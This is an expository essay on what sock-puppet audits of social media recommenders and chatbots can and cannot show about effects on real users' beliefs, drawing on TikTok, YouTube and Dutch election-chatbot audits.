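# What sock-puppet audits can and cannot show about AI influence on real users

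## How outside audits work and the four steps from output to belief

An algorithm audit tests an automated system by sending it inputs, recording the outputs, and drawing conclusions about how the system behaves. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators run these audits on chatbots and social media feeds. A feed's recommender is the algorithm that selects and orders the posts or videos a user sees. Instead of studying real users, many auditors create fake accounts called sock puppets, operate them by hand or with software as an ordinary person might, and log the system's responses. Readers often take the results as evidence of influence, assuming that if a feed leans one way, it must be pushing its audience that way.

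Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe a large sock-puppet audit in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, the team opened 21 new TikTok accounts on 21 phones, gave each an invented name and an age between 22 and 24, and faked its location in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, 18 accounts each watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party; the other three skipped this stage. For the next six days, software scrolled through the "For You" feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, and logged what appeared. Then the team wiped the phones and started again. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team reports that only 323 of 567 attempted runs were usable, because phones lost their connection and TikTok flagged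 some accounts as bots. The usable runs yielded more than 280,000 recommendations, and accounts with a Republican viewing history received about 11.5% more material favourable to their own side than accounts with a Democratic one.

A sock puppet's persona is the set of traits and habits a researcher gives it (here an age, a state and a one-sided viewing history). Some personas are based more closely on particular people. 5Rights Foundation's *Avatars in Mexico* (2026) interviewed children, collected recordings of their feeds and lists of the accounts they followed, and ran profiles that mimic how real children behave online. In a chatbot audit, the persona can be a few lines of text. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked the chatbots for voting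 advice (Euronews, 2025).

### What a system does with a user's history

A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look at, so a recommender system selects which ones to show each user. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides this selection into five steps. The system takes the stock of available content, removes what breaks the platform's rules, picks out candidates that the user may like, ranks them by predicted interest, and partly reshuffles the ranking, for instance to keep similar items apart. Most platforms predict interest by combining two methods that draw on users' history. If two users liked the same things in the past, collaborative filtering offers one of them what the other has since enjoyed. Content-based methods offer items that resemble the user's earlier choices.

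The user's reaction to each recommendation then becomes part of the history behind the next one. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) call this a feedback loop in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, and it makes the number of possible user histories too large to test them all. The loop also means that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice, because past actions, including those of other users, change the starting point (AlgorithmWatch, *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*, 2022).

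A chatbot generates a reply from the text it receives instead of ranking existing posts. That text includes the user's earlier messages and, in products with a memory feature, details from previous conversations. An opening line such as "I rent my home and immigration worries me" can therefore personalize the replies, as watching several hundred videos personalizes a TikTok feed.

Companies treat the details of their systems as trade secrets. Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, so they can choose inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect what happens in between. Even published code can be hard to interpret. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the discussion site Reddit made part of its ranking code public, and expert programmers then disagreed openly about what that part did. An algorithm's behaviour also depends on the data it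 processes, so investigators who have the code still end up feeding it data and watching the result. Nor can auditors draw a representative sample of a platform's users, because only the platform knows who they are.

### Five designs for an audit

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later variant, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". They assign the names at random, so a difference in replies can be attributed to the name. Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this approach to internet platforms and described five designs.

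In a code audit, researchers obtain and examine the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, they don't interact with the platform but gather information from ordinary users, through surveys or search records that users agree to share. Because researchers don't randomly assign users to different conditions, causes are hard to identify. In a scraping audit, researchers send repeated automated queries, without a built-up user identity, and record the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. In a sock-puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, and the researcher can vary one characteristic while holding the others fixed. In a collaborative, or crowdsourced, audit, paid or volunteer humans replace the programs and follow the researcher's instructions.

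Regulators now use more than one of these methods. In June, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced that staff would use fictional accounts with ages from 13 to 17 to observe what social media and video services recommend to children, which is a sock-puppet audit. In a separate *Transparency notice*, Ofcom planned to send queries to paid search and generative AI interfaces and check whether the responses contained material harmful to children, which is closer to scraping.

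Sandvig and colleagues preferred the collaborative design. They expected American computer-crime law to make sock puppets impractical in most important cases. The law has since loosened somewhat. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 court decision that allowed researchers to break platforms' terms of service for research. Sock puppets have become a common tool for auditing opaque recommenders. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) summarizes the usual procedure in three steps: build up a history for each account, follow the recommendations outward from a starting video, and compare accounts statistically.

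With random assignment, such a comparison can support a causal claim. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of language models that choose between hotels, explains why. The researchers invent the hotel profiles and assign their attributes at random, so a consistent difference in the model's choices shows that the attribute affects the system's output.

An effect of that kind was enough for the résumé studies. They tested whether employers discriminate, and the discrimination occurs in the employer's reply, even if the applicant, like Lakisha, is fictitious. But a claim that a feed or a chatbot changes minds is about an effect on the user, and a sock-puppet audit has no real user in whom to measure it.

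### Four steps from output to belief

Four steps lead from an audit log to a claim about belief: served output, exposure, uptake and effect on beliefs. Two examples illustrate these steps throughout. In one, TikTok places a video attacking the Democratic Party in the feed of an account with a Democratic viewing history. In the other, a chatbot recommends the PVV, the Dutch radical-right Party for Freedom, to a voter whose stated views fit a different party.

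Served output is the content or answers a system gives an account, real or synthetic. To establish it, an auditor needs a record of the inputs and responses. Any claim of slant also requires comparison accounts that differ in a known way. Someone must also label the content. Ibrahim and colleagues classified videos by majority vote among three language models, using English transcripts that were available for about 23% of the distinct videos. In the Dutch case, each profile was designed to match a particular party, so the auditors could check the results against it. One of two parties, the PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, ranked first in more than 56% of cases, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Sock puppets are well suited to measuring served output, but only for the personas and weeks the auditor chose.

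Exposure is what real users see or hear from the system, and how often. For the video, measuring exposure means finding out how many real Democrats received it or something like it, and what share of their viewing such videos made up. The evidence has to come from real accounts, through platform logs, screen recordings or records that users hand over. A test account is a poor substitute because it has so little history. The TikTok accounts were a week old at most, and Ibrahim and colleagues limit their findings to the first stage of an account's life.

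The same team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report a rise in Republican-aligned content than Democrats were to report a rise in Democratic-aligned content. This fits the audit but is modest evidence of exposure, because the sample was not nationally representative (55% Republicans and 31% Democrats) and respondents were describing from memory how their feeds had changed over a year. Sandvig and colleagues warn that self-reports can have error rates as high as 50%, compared with measured behaviour, when respondents feel pressure to give a particular answer.

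For the chatbot, exposure depends on how many voters ask for advice. AlgoSoc found that among Dutch citizens aged 55 and over, 5.9% said they were likely to consult AI for political advice, 9.9% said they might, and 84.2% said they were not likely to. Actual use could be higher or lower than these stated intentions. A real voter may also type something much vaguer than a complete political profile and receive a different answer.

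Uptake is what real users click, watch, read or follow from what reaches them. A Democrat may watch the hostile video to the end or swipe it away after two seconds. A voter may read the chatbot's recommendation and look up the party's programme, or may have asked only for amusement. Only records of behaviour can distinguish these cases. An old example comes from SABRE, the airline reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM. Employees learned that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one, and the company later arranged the display in its own favour. The order of the flights was served output, but its commercial value came from this tendency among users, which could not be learned from the display alone.

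In a sock-puppet audit, the researcher settles uptake in advance. The TikTok programs watched whatever the feed showed them. Morosini and colleagues gave their 1,120 accounts on the social network X more freedom by using a language model to choose, based on a description of the persona, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. This behaviour is more varied than a fixed script, and the feed can respond to it, but it does not measure what people with those traits would do.

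The effect on beliefs is the difference between what a person believes after using the system and what the same person would have believed with a different system or none. Researchers cannot directly observe what the person would have believed, known as the counterfactual, because the person did use the system. A before-and-after survey is not enough, because beliefs also change with the news, the campaign and conversations at home. Researchers need to measure beliefs in both the users and a comparison group that resembles them in every relevant way, ideally created by random assignment.

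They also have to choose an alternative to compare against. The Dutch voter might otherwise have used StemWijzer, an established voting-advice tool, asked a friend, or sought no advice, and the chatbot's effect may differ in each comparison. For a feed, the obvious alternative is a chronological list, but *Evaluating recommender systems* notes that such a list is not neutral because it favours people who post often and people in nearby time zones. Audits also use counterfactuals, which can be confused with these. When Morosini and colleagues ask what X would have shown the same persona with a different stated age, they compare two outputs and don't measure anyone's beliefs.

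Some invented figures show how much the later steps matter. Suppose that one voter in ten asks a chatbot for advice and gets a slanted answer, that half of them take it seriously, and that the answer raises support for the recommended party by four percentage points among that half. If nobody else is affected, average support across the electorate rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.2 points. With other figures, the result could be many times larger, close to zero, or even negative if the advice annoyed people. A log of the chatbot's answers to 200 profiles per party contains none of these three numbers. It shows only the slant, which isn't necessary for influence, since even a balanced feed might change what its users think.

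Ibrahim and colleagues accept this limit and state that their audit does not assess changes in attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. The field's aims are broader, however. A definition by Metaxa and colleagues, which appears in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), includes conclusions about an algorithm's "possible external impact" among the purposes of an audit. According to *Why am I seeing this* (2024), auditors left real users out to maintain control, since people bring habits and prior opinions that a researcher can neither set nor fully observe. Those habits and opinions also help determine whether a message persuades anyone. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on the data that auditors need, argues that a comprehensive audit should also examine how a system's outputs influence people's decisions.

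A sock puppet has no beliefs, so its log cannot show persuasion, even if researchers refine the persona or add more accounts. It remains unclear what other evidence researchers need to learn about real users' beliefs from the log, and whether they can combine that evidence with the audit when it comes from different people, different months and a different version of the system.

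## What a sock-puppet audit estimates

A sock-puppet log can still support a causal claim about the platform. Morosini and colleagues use a simple formal model of an account and its feed to define the quantity that such a claim is about.

### The platform as a rule and the user as a policy

Every account has signals, which are the facts about its owner that the platform can see or infer, such as the birth date on the profile or a location guessed from the IP address. It also has a history of what the platform has shown it and how it reacted. The platform applies a rule that uses the signals and the history to give each available item a probability of being shown next, since the choice may be partly random.

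The account follows a policy, written π. For any item on the screen, the policy gives the probability of each possible action, such as liking the post, following its author or scrolling past. In a scripted audit, the policy is a short program. In Morosini and colleagues' study, it is a written persona together with the language model that acts it out. After the run, the auditor summarizes it in one number, such as the percentage of posts that were political.

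Let m(s, π) stand for the average of that number over many runs with signals s and policy π. The policy-conditional signal response is

Δ = m(s₁, π) − m(s₀, π)

Suppose profile s₁ states an age of 55, profile s₀ states an age of 25, and the policy π imitates a progressive voter. Then Δ is the effect of stated age on the feed of an account that behaves like that voter. The two accounts may act differently. If the older profile receives more political posts in the first hour and accounts following π tend to like such posts, that profile will like more of them and may then receive still more. Δ includes this knock-on effect because the auditor fixes the rule for reacting, not the reactions.

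Many audits compare accounts that differ in both signals and behaviour, and so estimate m(s₁, π₁) − m(s₀, π₀). Adding and subtracting m(s₀, π₁) splits this difference into two parts:

m(s₁, π₁) − m(s₀, π₀) = (m(s₁, π₁) − m(s₀, π₁)) + (m(s₀, π₁) − m(s₀, π₀))

The first bracket is the platform's response to the signals, and the second is its response to the behaviour. An auditor with only two kinds of account observes the sum and cannot tell how much each response contributes. The following table uses invented figures for the share of political posts in a feed.

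| | Policy: like political posts | Policy: ignore political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age 55 | 30% | 20% |
| Stated age 25 | 28% | 12% |

The effect of age depends on how an account behaves, which is why the definition is conditional on a policy. Age makes a difference of 2 points among accounts that like political posts and 8 points among accounts that ignore them. An auditor who compares a 55-year-old who likes political posts with a 25-year-old who ignores them finds a gap of 18 points and may conclude that the platform steers politics towards older people, but the two accounts also differ in behaviour.

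Auditors can also vary behaviour on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues compared TikTok accounts with different viewing histories to estimate how the feed responds to what an account has watched. Their comparison does not show how TikTok responds to a user's age or home state. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's user controls, introduces account cloning, in which researchers duplicate puppets from one initial run so that the copies share a history when a setting changes.

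Recommendations also depend on other users. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, trace each recommendation to the algorithm, the user's own information and the data on which the company trained the system. A narrow feed is therefore weak evidence against the algorithm, as in their example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests something else. An outside auditor can change a puppet's information and see how its recommendations change, but cannot change the training data, so any estimate of Δ applies to the platform as its other users had shaped it at the time.

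### Why random assignment supports the claim

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Tschantz, Datta and colleagues prove that an auditor who cannot rewind the platform and repeat a run with a different input cannot show with certainty, from inputs and outputs alone, that an input affects an output. A system that ignored its inputs could have produced the same log by coincidence. They also prove that detecting such an effect is a problem of causal inference, so auditors can use the statistics of ordinary experiments to show it with high probability.

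To estimate Δ, an audit starts with interchangeable accounts, assigns the signals at random, treats the accounts alike in every other respect, and uses enough of them that the groups are unlikely to differ much by chance. Morosini and colleagues divided the 80 accounts of each persona into four groups of 20. One group kept the baseline profile, and the others had a different location, age or gender. The language model may react to posts in ways that no human would, but it does so in all four groups, and subtracting one group's result from another's removes any distortion that is equally large in both. The model only needs to behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalization. This makes Δ easier to estimate but narrows its meaning, because if nobody behaves like the persona, even a perfect estimate doesn't describe any real user's feed.

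Tschantz and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether visiting websites about cars affected the ads Google showed. They opened ten browsers, sent five chosen at random to car websites, left the other five idle, and then recorded the ads each received on a news page. They counted the ads containing words such as "BMW" and compared the two groups. Ten browsers can form two labelled groups of five in 252 ways. If the visits had no effect, the actual grouping would be no more likely than any other to show the largest gap in the count. When it alone does, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Across 20 repetitions, this probability fell below the usual 5% threshold 18 times. The test requires no knowledge of how Google selects ads. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) also uses it, and aims only to show that a type of input affects a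 type of output.

The unit in these calculations is the account. When Tschantz and colleagues repeated the experiment with both groups idle, each permutation test produced one false alarm, about as many as expected by chance. A chi-squared test produced twelve because it treated every ad as an independent observation. Ads in the same browser tend to resemble one another, so a thousand ads from ten browsers provide far less information than a thousand from a thousand browsers. For the same reason, the 323 usable runs in the TikTok audit are a better guide to its precision than the 280,000 recommendations they produced.

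Some problems remain even with random assignment. Accounts can affect one another. In one trial, browsers running alone received 37 different ads, while those running alongside seven others received 25. A permutation test can still detect an effect, but the effect's size may differ from what a lone user would experience. Lost accounts can also bias the comparison if one group loses more than another, although Morosini and colleagues found no evidence of this. Finally, an auditor cannot conclude from a null result that the platform ignores a signal, because that would require ruling out an effect under every possible sequence of inputs.

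### Four assumptions about people

Randomly assigning signals to accounts doesn't make the accounts representative of users. Tschantz and colleagues note that researchers need a random sample to show that an effect is widespread, but not to prove that it exists. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, make a similar point about experiments: a randomized study's estimate may be correct for its participants but wrong for the population of interest. The participants in a sock-puppet audit differ even more from that population, because they are not people. Applying the audit's result to the beliefs of real users requires four assumptions.

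The puppets must resemble real users in their signals, behaviour and length of history. Morosini and colleagues used only new accounts, and they acknowledge that X may weight profile details differently for established users. A platform may also recognize automated accounts and serve them unusual content. The measured effect would then be real, but ordinary users might never encounter it. *External Validity* (2015) cites Campbell and Stanley's older, broader definition of the problem, which covers the people, settings, treatments and measurements to which a result extends.

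The audit must also use the right counterfactual. Δ compares two accounts that both use the recommender, whereas a claim of harm usually compares life with the recommender to life without it or with a different one. Morosini and colleagues use X's chronological feed as the baseline for its algorithmic one. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses, as one of its baselines, the share of matching videos that each bot received early on, before the feed had noticeably adapted to its interests. Another possible baseline is what the user would have looked for unaided. The same log can show amplification against one baseline and none against another.

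Auditors also need to know how much of a real person's viewing starts from a recommendation and which recommendations that person accepts. Counterfactual bots, which start from the recorded histories of real users, provide only part of this information.

Finally, researchers must know how people's beliefs respond to what they see, including how long any change lasts.

### A worked example with invented figures

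Suppose an audit finds that 40% of the videos recommended to puppets with a partisan history are partisan, compared with 5% for puppets with a neutral history. A real user who resembles the partisan puppet watches 100 videos a week, 30 of them from recommendations. If the user watches recommended videos in the same proportions as the platform serves them, 12 of the 30 are partisan, compared with 1.5 if the user had the neutral puppet's feed. Relative to the neutral feed, the recommender adds 0.30 × (40 − 5), or 10.5 percentage points, to the partisan share of the user's viewing.

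But a person with a partisan history probably likes partisan videos. Suppose that, without recommendations, this user would have searched for 30 other videos and chosen partisan ones 45% of the time, watching 13.5 partisan videos instead of 12. The recommender's contribution is then 0.30 × (40 − 45), or −1.5 points. Both calculations use the same audit log, and the sign changes because of the 45%, which a sock-puppet audit cannot measure. If the user would instead have closed the app, the recommender has added 12 partisan videos and 18 others to the week, and its estimated effect depends on whether the researcher is interested in the share of partisan videos or the number.

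Selective uptake changes the answer again. If the user is half as likely to pick a partisan recommendation as any other, 25% of their choices are partisan when the feed is 40% partisan, and about 2.6% are when the feed is 5% partisan. The increase over the neutral baseline falls from 10.5 to about 6.7 percentage points.

Estimating the effect on beliefs requires knowing how much attitudes respond to viewing. If each additional percentage point of partisan viewing moves a person's attitude by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, the first calculation gives a shift of 1.05 points towards the party, and the second gives a shift of 0.15 points away from it. If 2% of users resemble the puppet and nobody else is affected, the average shift across all users is 0.021 points towards the party or 0.003 points away. Even when the average is this small, a minority can change substantially, and 2% of 50 million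 users is a million people.

### Why average effects may not multiply

Multiplying one average by another also assumes that the people whose exposure changes respond to it like everyone else. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) includes a numerical example in which this multiplication gives a badly wrong answer. The example is easy to adapt to a feed with ten users and one partisan video.

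Of the ten users, three see the video only because of the recommender, and it puts them off the party. One would see the video only without the recommender, and would also be put off. The video would win over the other six, but the recommender doesn't change whether they see it. The party therefore loses three supporters because of the recommender and keeps one it would otherwise have lost, an average change in support of −0.2. Multiplying the average effects gives a small gain instead. The recommender raises exposure by 0.2 on average, because three users gain the video and one loses it. Seeing the video raises support by 0.2 on average, because it persuades six users and repels four. The product is a gain of 0.04.

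Two perfectly conducted experiments, one on exposure and one on persuasion, would yield the two positive averages without revealing that multiplying them can mislead. Glynn (2012) shows in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* that such calculations can reverse the sign of an effect or hide it entirely. Among other remedies, he recommends estimating the steps separately within subgroups. That helps if the members of each subgroup respond alike at both steps, which researchers cannot fully check. Randomly assigning the recommender itself to real people and then measuring their beliefs avoids the multiplication because it estimates the total effect directly.

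### The amplification paradox

In the worked example, the recommender favours partisan videos but reduces how many the user watches. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) set out to explain a similar pattern in research on YouTube. Audits with automated accounts had found that following recommendations leads to more extreme content, but studies of real browsing records had found that recommendations were not the main route to it.

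Their agent-based model, a simulation that follows individual users under simple rules, contains 600 users ordered from left to right and 600 items on five topics. The Far Left and Far Right topics have 75 items each, Left and Right have 125 each, and Center has 200. Each user assigns every item a fixed utility, or personal value. A few users get high utility from the extreme topics, and the rest get very little. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, based on the ten users with the most similar histories. In each round it offers 20 new items, and the user picks one. Users first choose according to their preferences during a warm-up phase. The researchers then erase one user's history, insert a single starting item and record what follows.

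In the first simulation, the user picks at random from the recommendations, much like a puppet that follows them blindly. When the user starts with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rises from about 13% in the first step, close to the 12.5% share in the catalogue, to about 17% in the twentieth. Users who start with other kinds of items also receive increasingly extreme content.

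The second simulation keeps the recommender and the warm-up phase but lets users choose in proportion to utility. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the result with what each user would consume if they chose from the entire catalogue in the same way. Consumption of extreme topics never exceeds this baseline, so by their definition the recommender deamplifies them. Most users pass over niche items that they don't value, so the recommender is less likely to offer them. This doesn't depend on the political content, and the researchers expect the same pattern for a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry.

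The model shows that both sets of findings can be true of one recommender, and that an audit that leaves out preferences can get the direction of an effect on consumption wrong. Its creators compare it to an "existence proof" and report results for only one set of parameters, so it cannot show that YouTube works this way. Its baseline is also demanding, because no real person could survey the whole of YouTube before choosing. A recommender might fall short of that baseline and still bring people far more extreme content than they would have found by themselves. Most important for claims about belief, preferences in the model never change, so it offers no evidence against the possibility that a recommender gradually teaches people to like extreme videos.

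In other simulations, the users' opinions can change. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses language models to simulate the members of small social networks. Recommendations raise the final polarization score by between 0.05 and 0.12 from a baseline of 0.64. They also expose the simulated users to more posts, which seems to explain part of the increase, because the gap narrows when the researchers compare runs after equal numbers of exposures.

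Small choices about measurement can matter as much as assumptions about people. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate a simulation of whether recommenders make users' behaviour more alike. They paired similar users by their true preferences, whereas the original study used the algorithm's estimates. This changed one line of code among hundreds, but some recommenders then appeared to make behaviour less uniform than an ideal recommender would, rather than more uniform. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports a similar reversal. When researchers compare levels of use at the end of a simulation, heavier use of recommendations seems to broaden individual consumption, but at every fixed level of use, consumption narrows over time.

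Winecoff and colleagues defend simple models for demonstrating a possible mechanism, but argue that predicting the effect of a real intervention requires a model that reproduces the relevant conditions. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, come closer to this by fitting separate rules for what users see and what they retweet to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Their model described the next month's retweets better than a copy of the previous month's in every case except March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. In their simulations, a chronological feed made users' attention more varied and divided audiences less sharply. But the model assumes users never retweet a politician or news outlet that they did not retweet the month before, so it cannot represent a recommendation winning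 someone over to a new source. People may also share a post without changing their minds, so retweets do not directly measure changes in opinion.

### Questions that output alone can answer

None of these difficulties affects an audit that measures only a system's output. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method appropriate for "single-round" interactions, and cite an audit which found that commercial gender-classification software made systematic errors on darker-skinned women. The software receives a photograph and returns a label with no feedback loop, so any error is complete once the label appears.

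Some auditors want to know whether a system ever does a certain thing. One case is enough to show that it can, such as a chatbot recommending the PVV to a test voter whose answers clearly match another party, or a video service recommending self-harm material to an account with a stated age of 13. The auditors must document the inputs and judge the content correctly, but they don't need to estimate how many people were affected.

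Other audits test whether a system treats two groups differently. Tschantz and colleagues describe a study by Latanya Sweeney, who searched Google for first names common among Black or white Americans. Searches for the names associated with Black people returned more ads containing the word "arrest" from a background-check company. As in the résumé experiments, the unequal treatment is in the response itself. This result does not show whether readers of the ads thought worse of the people named.

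Regulators often need to know whether a company has broken a rule about what its platform shows people. Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of their personal data. A breach doesn't depend on whether any child bought or believed anything. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested TikTok with three pairs of puppets, each a minor and an adult with the same interests. Over ten days the puppets collected 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained some form of advertising. The minors saw formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show, less often than the adults did, and the ones they saw showed no sign of profiling. Other promotional videos, such as influencers' paid partnerships, did follow the minors' interests, and this profiling was five to eight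 times stronger than in the adults' formal advertisements.

TikTok appeared to comply with the law because the law's definition of an advertisement covers only formal ads. With three pairs of accounts, finding no profiling in those ads is weaker evidence than finding it in other promotions, but the audit addressed the legal question directly. Solarova and colleagues also argue that the EU should extend the ban to influencer and brand promotion because adolescents are poorly equipped to resist it. They base this claim about adolescents on psychological research with young people, since the test accounts could record which promotions TikTok showed but not whether anyone found them persuasive.

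## Sock-puppet audits of recommenders

Audits of feeds differ most in how the fake user behaves. In the oldest audits, software followed links from one recommendation to the next without logging in. Later auditors gave their accounts a viewing history or had them like and rewatch posts according to set rules, and most recently some have used a language model to control the accounts. More lifelike behaviour reveals more of a platform's personalization, but the log still contains only what the platform served to the account. Several well-known audits nevertheless use words such as "radicalization" or "exposure" for what their accounts recorded.

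### Following links without an account

In the late 2010s, journalists and non-profits suspected YouTube of gradually leading viewers from mild political videos to extreme ones. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for this progression among three groups of channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The Alt-lite entertains white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, while the Alt-right promotes goals such as a white ethnostate. The team labelled 281 channels by hand and added 68 media channels for comparison.

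From May to July 2019, the researchers repeatedly collected YouTube's recommendations for these channels without logging in. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as single videos. The researchers combined the results into a network, giving more weight to recommendations that YouTube made more often. For each starting group, they simulated 10,000 walks, each starting at a random channel and following up to five links. About 25% of walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reached an Alt-lite channel through channel recommendations, and about 4% of walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right one. Only about 0.05% of walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel through video recommendations. That figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of video recommendations led outside the team's list of channels, and the simulated walks could not leave the list.

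These figures measure the recommendations shown to a visitor with no history. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the gaps in their data, including the lack of personalization, "do not allow us to make bold claims" about the algorithm.

They make a stronger claim about a second analysis, which uses 72 million comments. They followed people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos and checked whether these people later commented on Alt-right ones. By 2018, about 12% of the 2017 group they could track had done so, compared with roughly 5% of people who had commented only on the media channels. Comments record real behaviour, so this analysis gives evidence of uptake. But Ribeiro and colleagues call the result "strong evidence for radicalization among YouTube users", and their definition of radicalization includes changes in beliefs and feelings. Only five of the 900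 comments they read criticized the video, which suggests that most commenters approved of what they had watched but doesn't show that anyone's views had changed. Someone who already held Alt-right views in 2017 may have discovered the Alt-right channels a year later, as the channels' audience grew. The comments also don't show whether a recommendation led anyone there.

Later evidence made the pipeline look less likely. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) cites a study in which most people who watched far-right videos arrived from search results, the home page or another website, which counts against the idea that viewers drift from one suggested video to the next. The recommender may still play a role, because the home page is itself a list of recommendations. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit, also led the later simulation of the amplification paradox, in which a user who blindly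 follows recommendations gives a misleading picture of what people with preferences consume.

### Accounts that watch

Two early studies found that 5% and 16% of YouTube's recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), the preprint of an audit by Haroon and colleagues, argues that these figures probably underestimate the problem, because the studies simulated visitors without a watch history, who never set off the feedback loop that shapes a real viewer's recommendations. Records of real users include this loop, but they don't separate YouTube's choices from the user's own. As a compromise, Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts on watch histories with different political leanings and then tracked what YouTube recommended.

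In the 2023 published version, partisan accounts received mostly videos that matched their politics. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme further along the trail. A growing share came from channels the team classed as problematic, but it never exceeded 2.5%. In the preprint, the researchers attribute the "observed radicalization" solely to YouTube's recommendations. This is reasonable, since no human choices interfered, but they observed a changing list of videos, which is served output.

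For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had sock-puppet accounts each watch 40 videos on a single topic, such as the Alt-Right or the political left. The topic then took up more of the home page, but never more than half, and the suggestions beside each video changed less. For this reason, Liu and colleagues avoid the term "filter bubble", which suggests that a user sees nothing else. Clicking "Not interested" on unwanted recommendations removed 88% of them on average. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, however, 44% did not know that the button existed. The audit shows what the button can do, but its benefit to real viewers depends on how many use it, and only the survey offers any evidence of that.

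The TikTok election audit by Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on watching. Its accounts with a Democratic history were shown anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while those with a Republican history were shown anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. In a preprint of the audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew. They modelled feeds that select videos by likes, comments, followers and similar measures. None of 48 such models produced a skew as large as TikTok's, according to the team's later account, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. A hidden measure of engagement could explain the skew only if the gap between the parties on that measure were 98 times the gap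 in likes.

These checks make popularity an unlikely explanation for the skew, but they are less able to rule out an effect of the channels used to train the accounts. The researchers matched Republican and Democratic channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones more often to officeholders. The researchers list this difference as a limitation. If TikTok treats fans of influencers differently from fans of politicians, some of the skew may reflect that rather than party.

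Descriptions of the results become stronger the further they get from the data. The *Nature* abstract by Ibrahim and colleagues reports "partisan imbalances in political information exposure". For the test accounts, this refers to what they were served, and the team's survey of real users gives only modest support for extending the finding to them. In their later account, the researchers note that young Americans shifted ten percentage points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, and that even modest asymmetries can have "outsized consequences for democratic discourse". They do not claim that the feed caused the shift, but a reader could easily infer it. PsyPost's headline, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, describes only what the accounts recorded. Raw Story's *Researchers expose algorithm skew that boosted Trump in 2024* presents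 the same audit as a finding about votes, which would require all four steps.

Watching political videos may not always be enough to personalize a TikTok feed politically. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many left- or right-leaning election videos, but their feeds showed no meaningful political personalization. In the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, political recommendations jumped as soon as the training ended. Recording a feed can also train it, because TikTok plays each video automatically. The comment-section team avoided this by collecting recommendations without registering a view. The accounts in Ibrahim and colleagues' audit watched everything they received, so the six days of measurement also continued their training.

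Parents in Kyrgyzstan fear that YouTube encourages their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. For their audit, *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) had research assistants identify the languages in 10,741 videos from YouTube's search results and recommendations. YouTube favoured Russian, and an account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account. The results were similar in the capital, where people speak both languages, and in a village where they rarely speak Russian.

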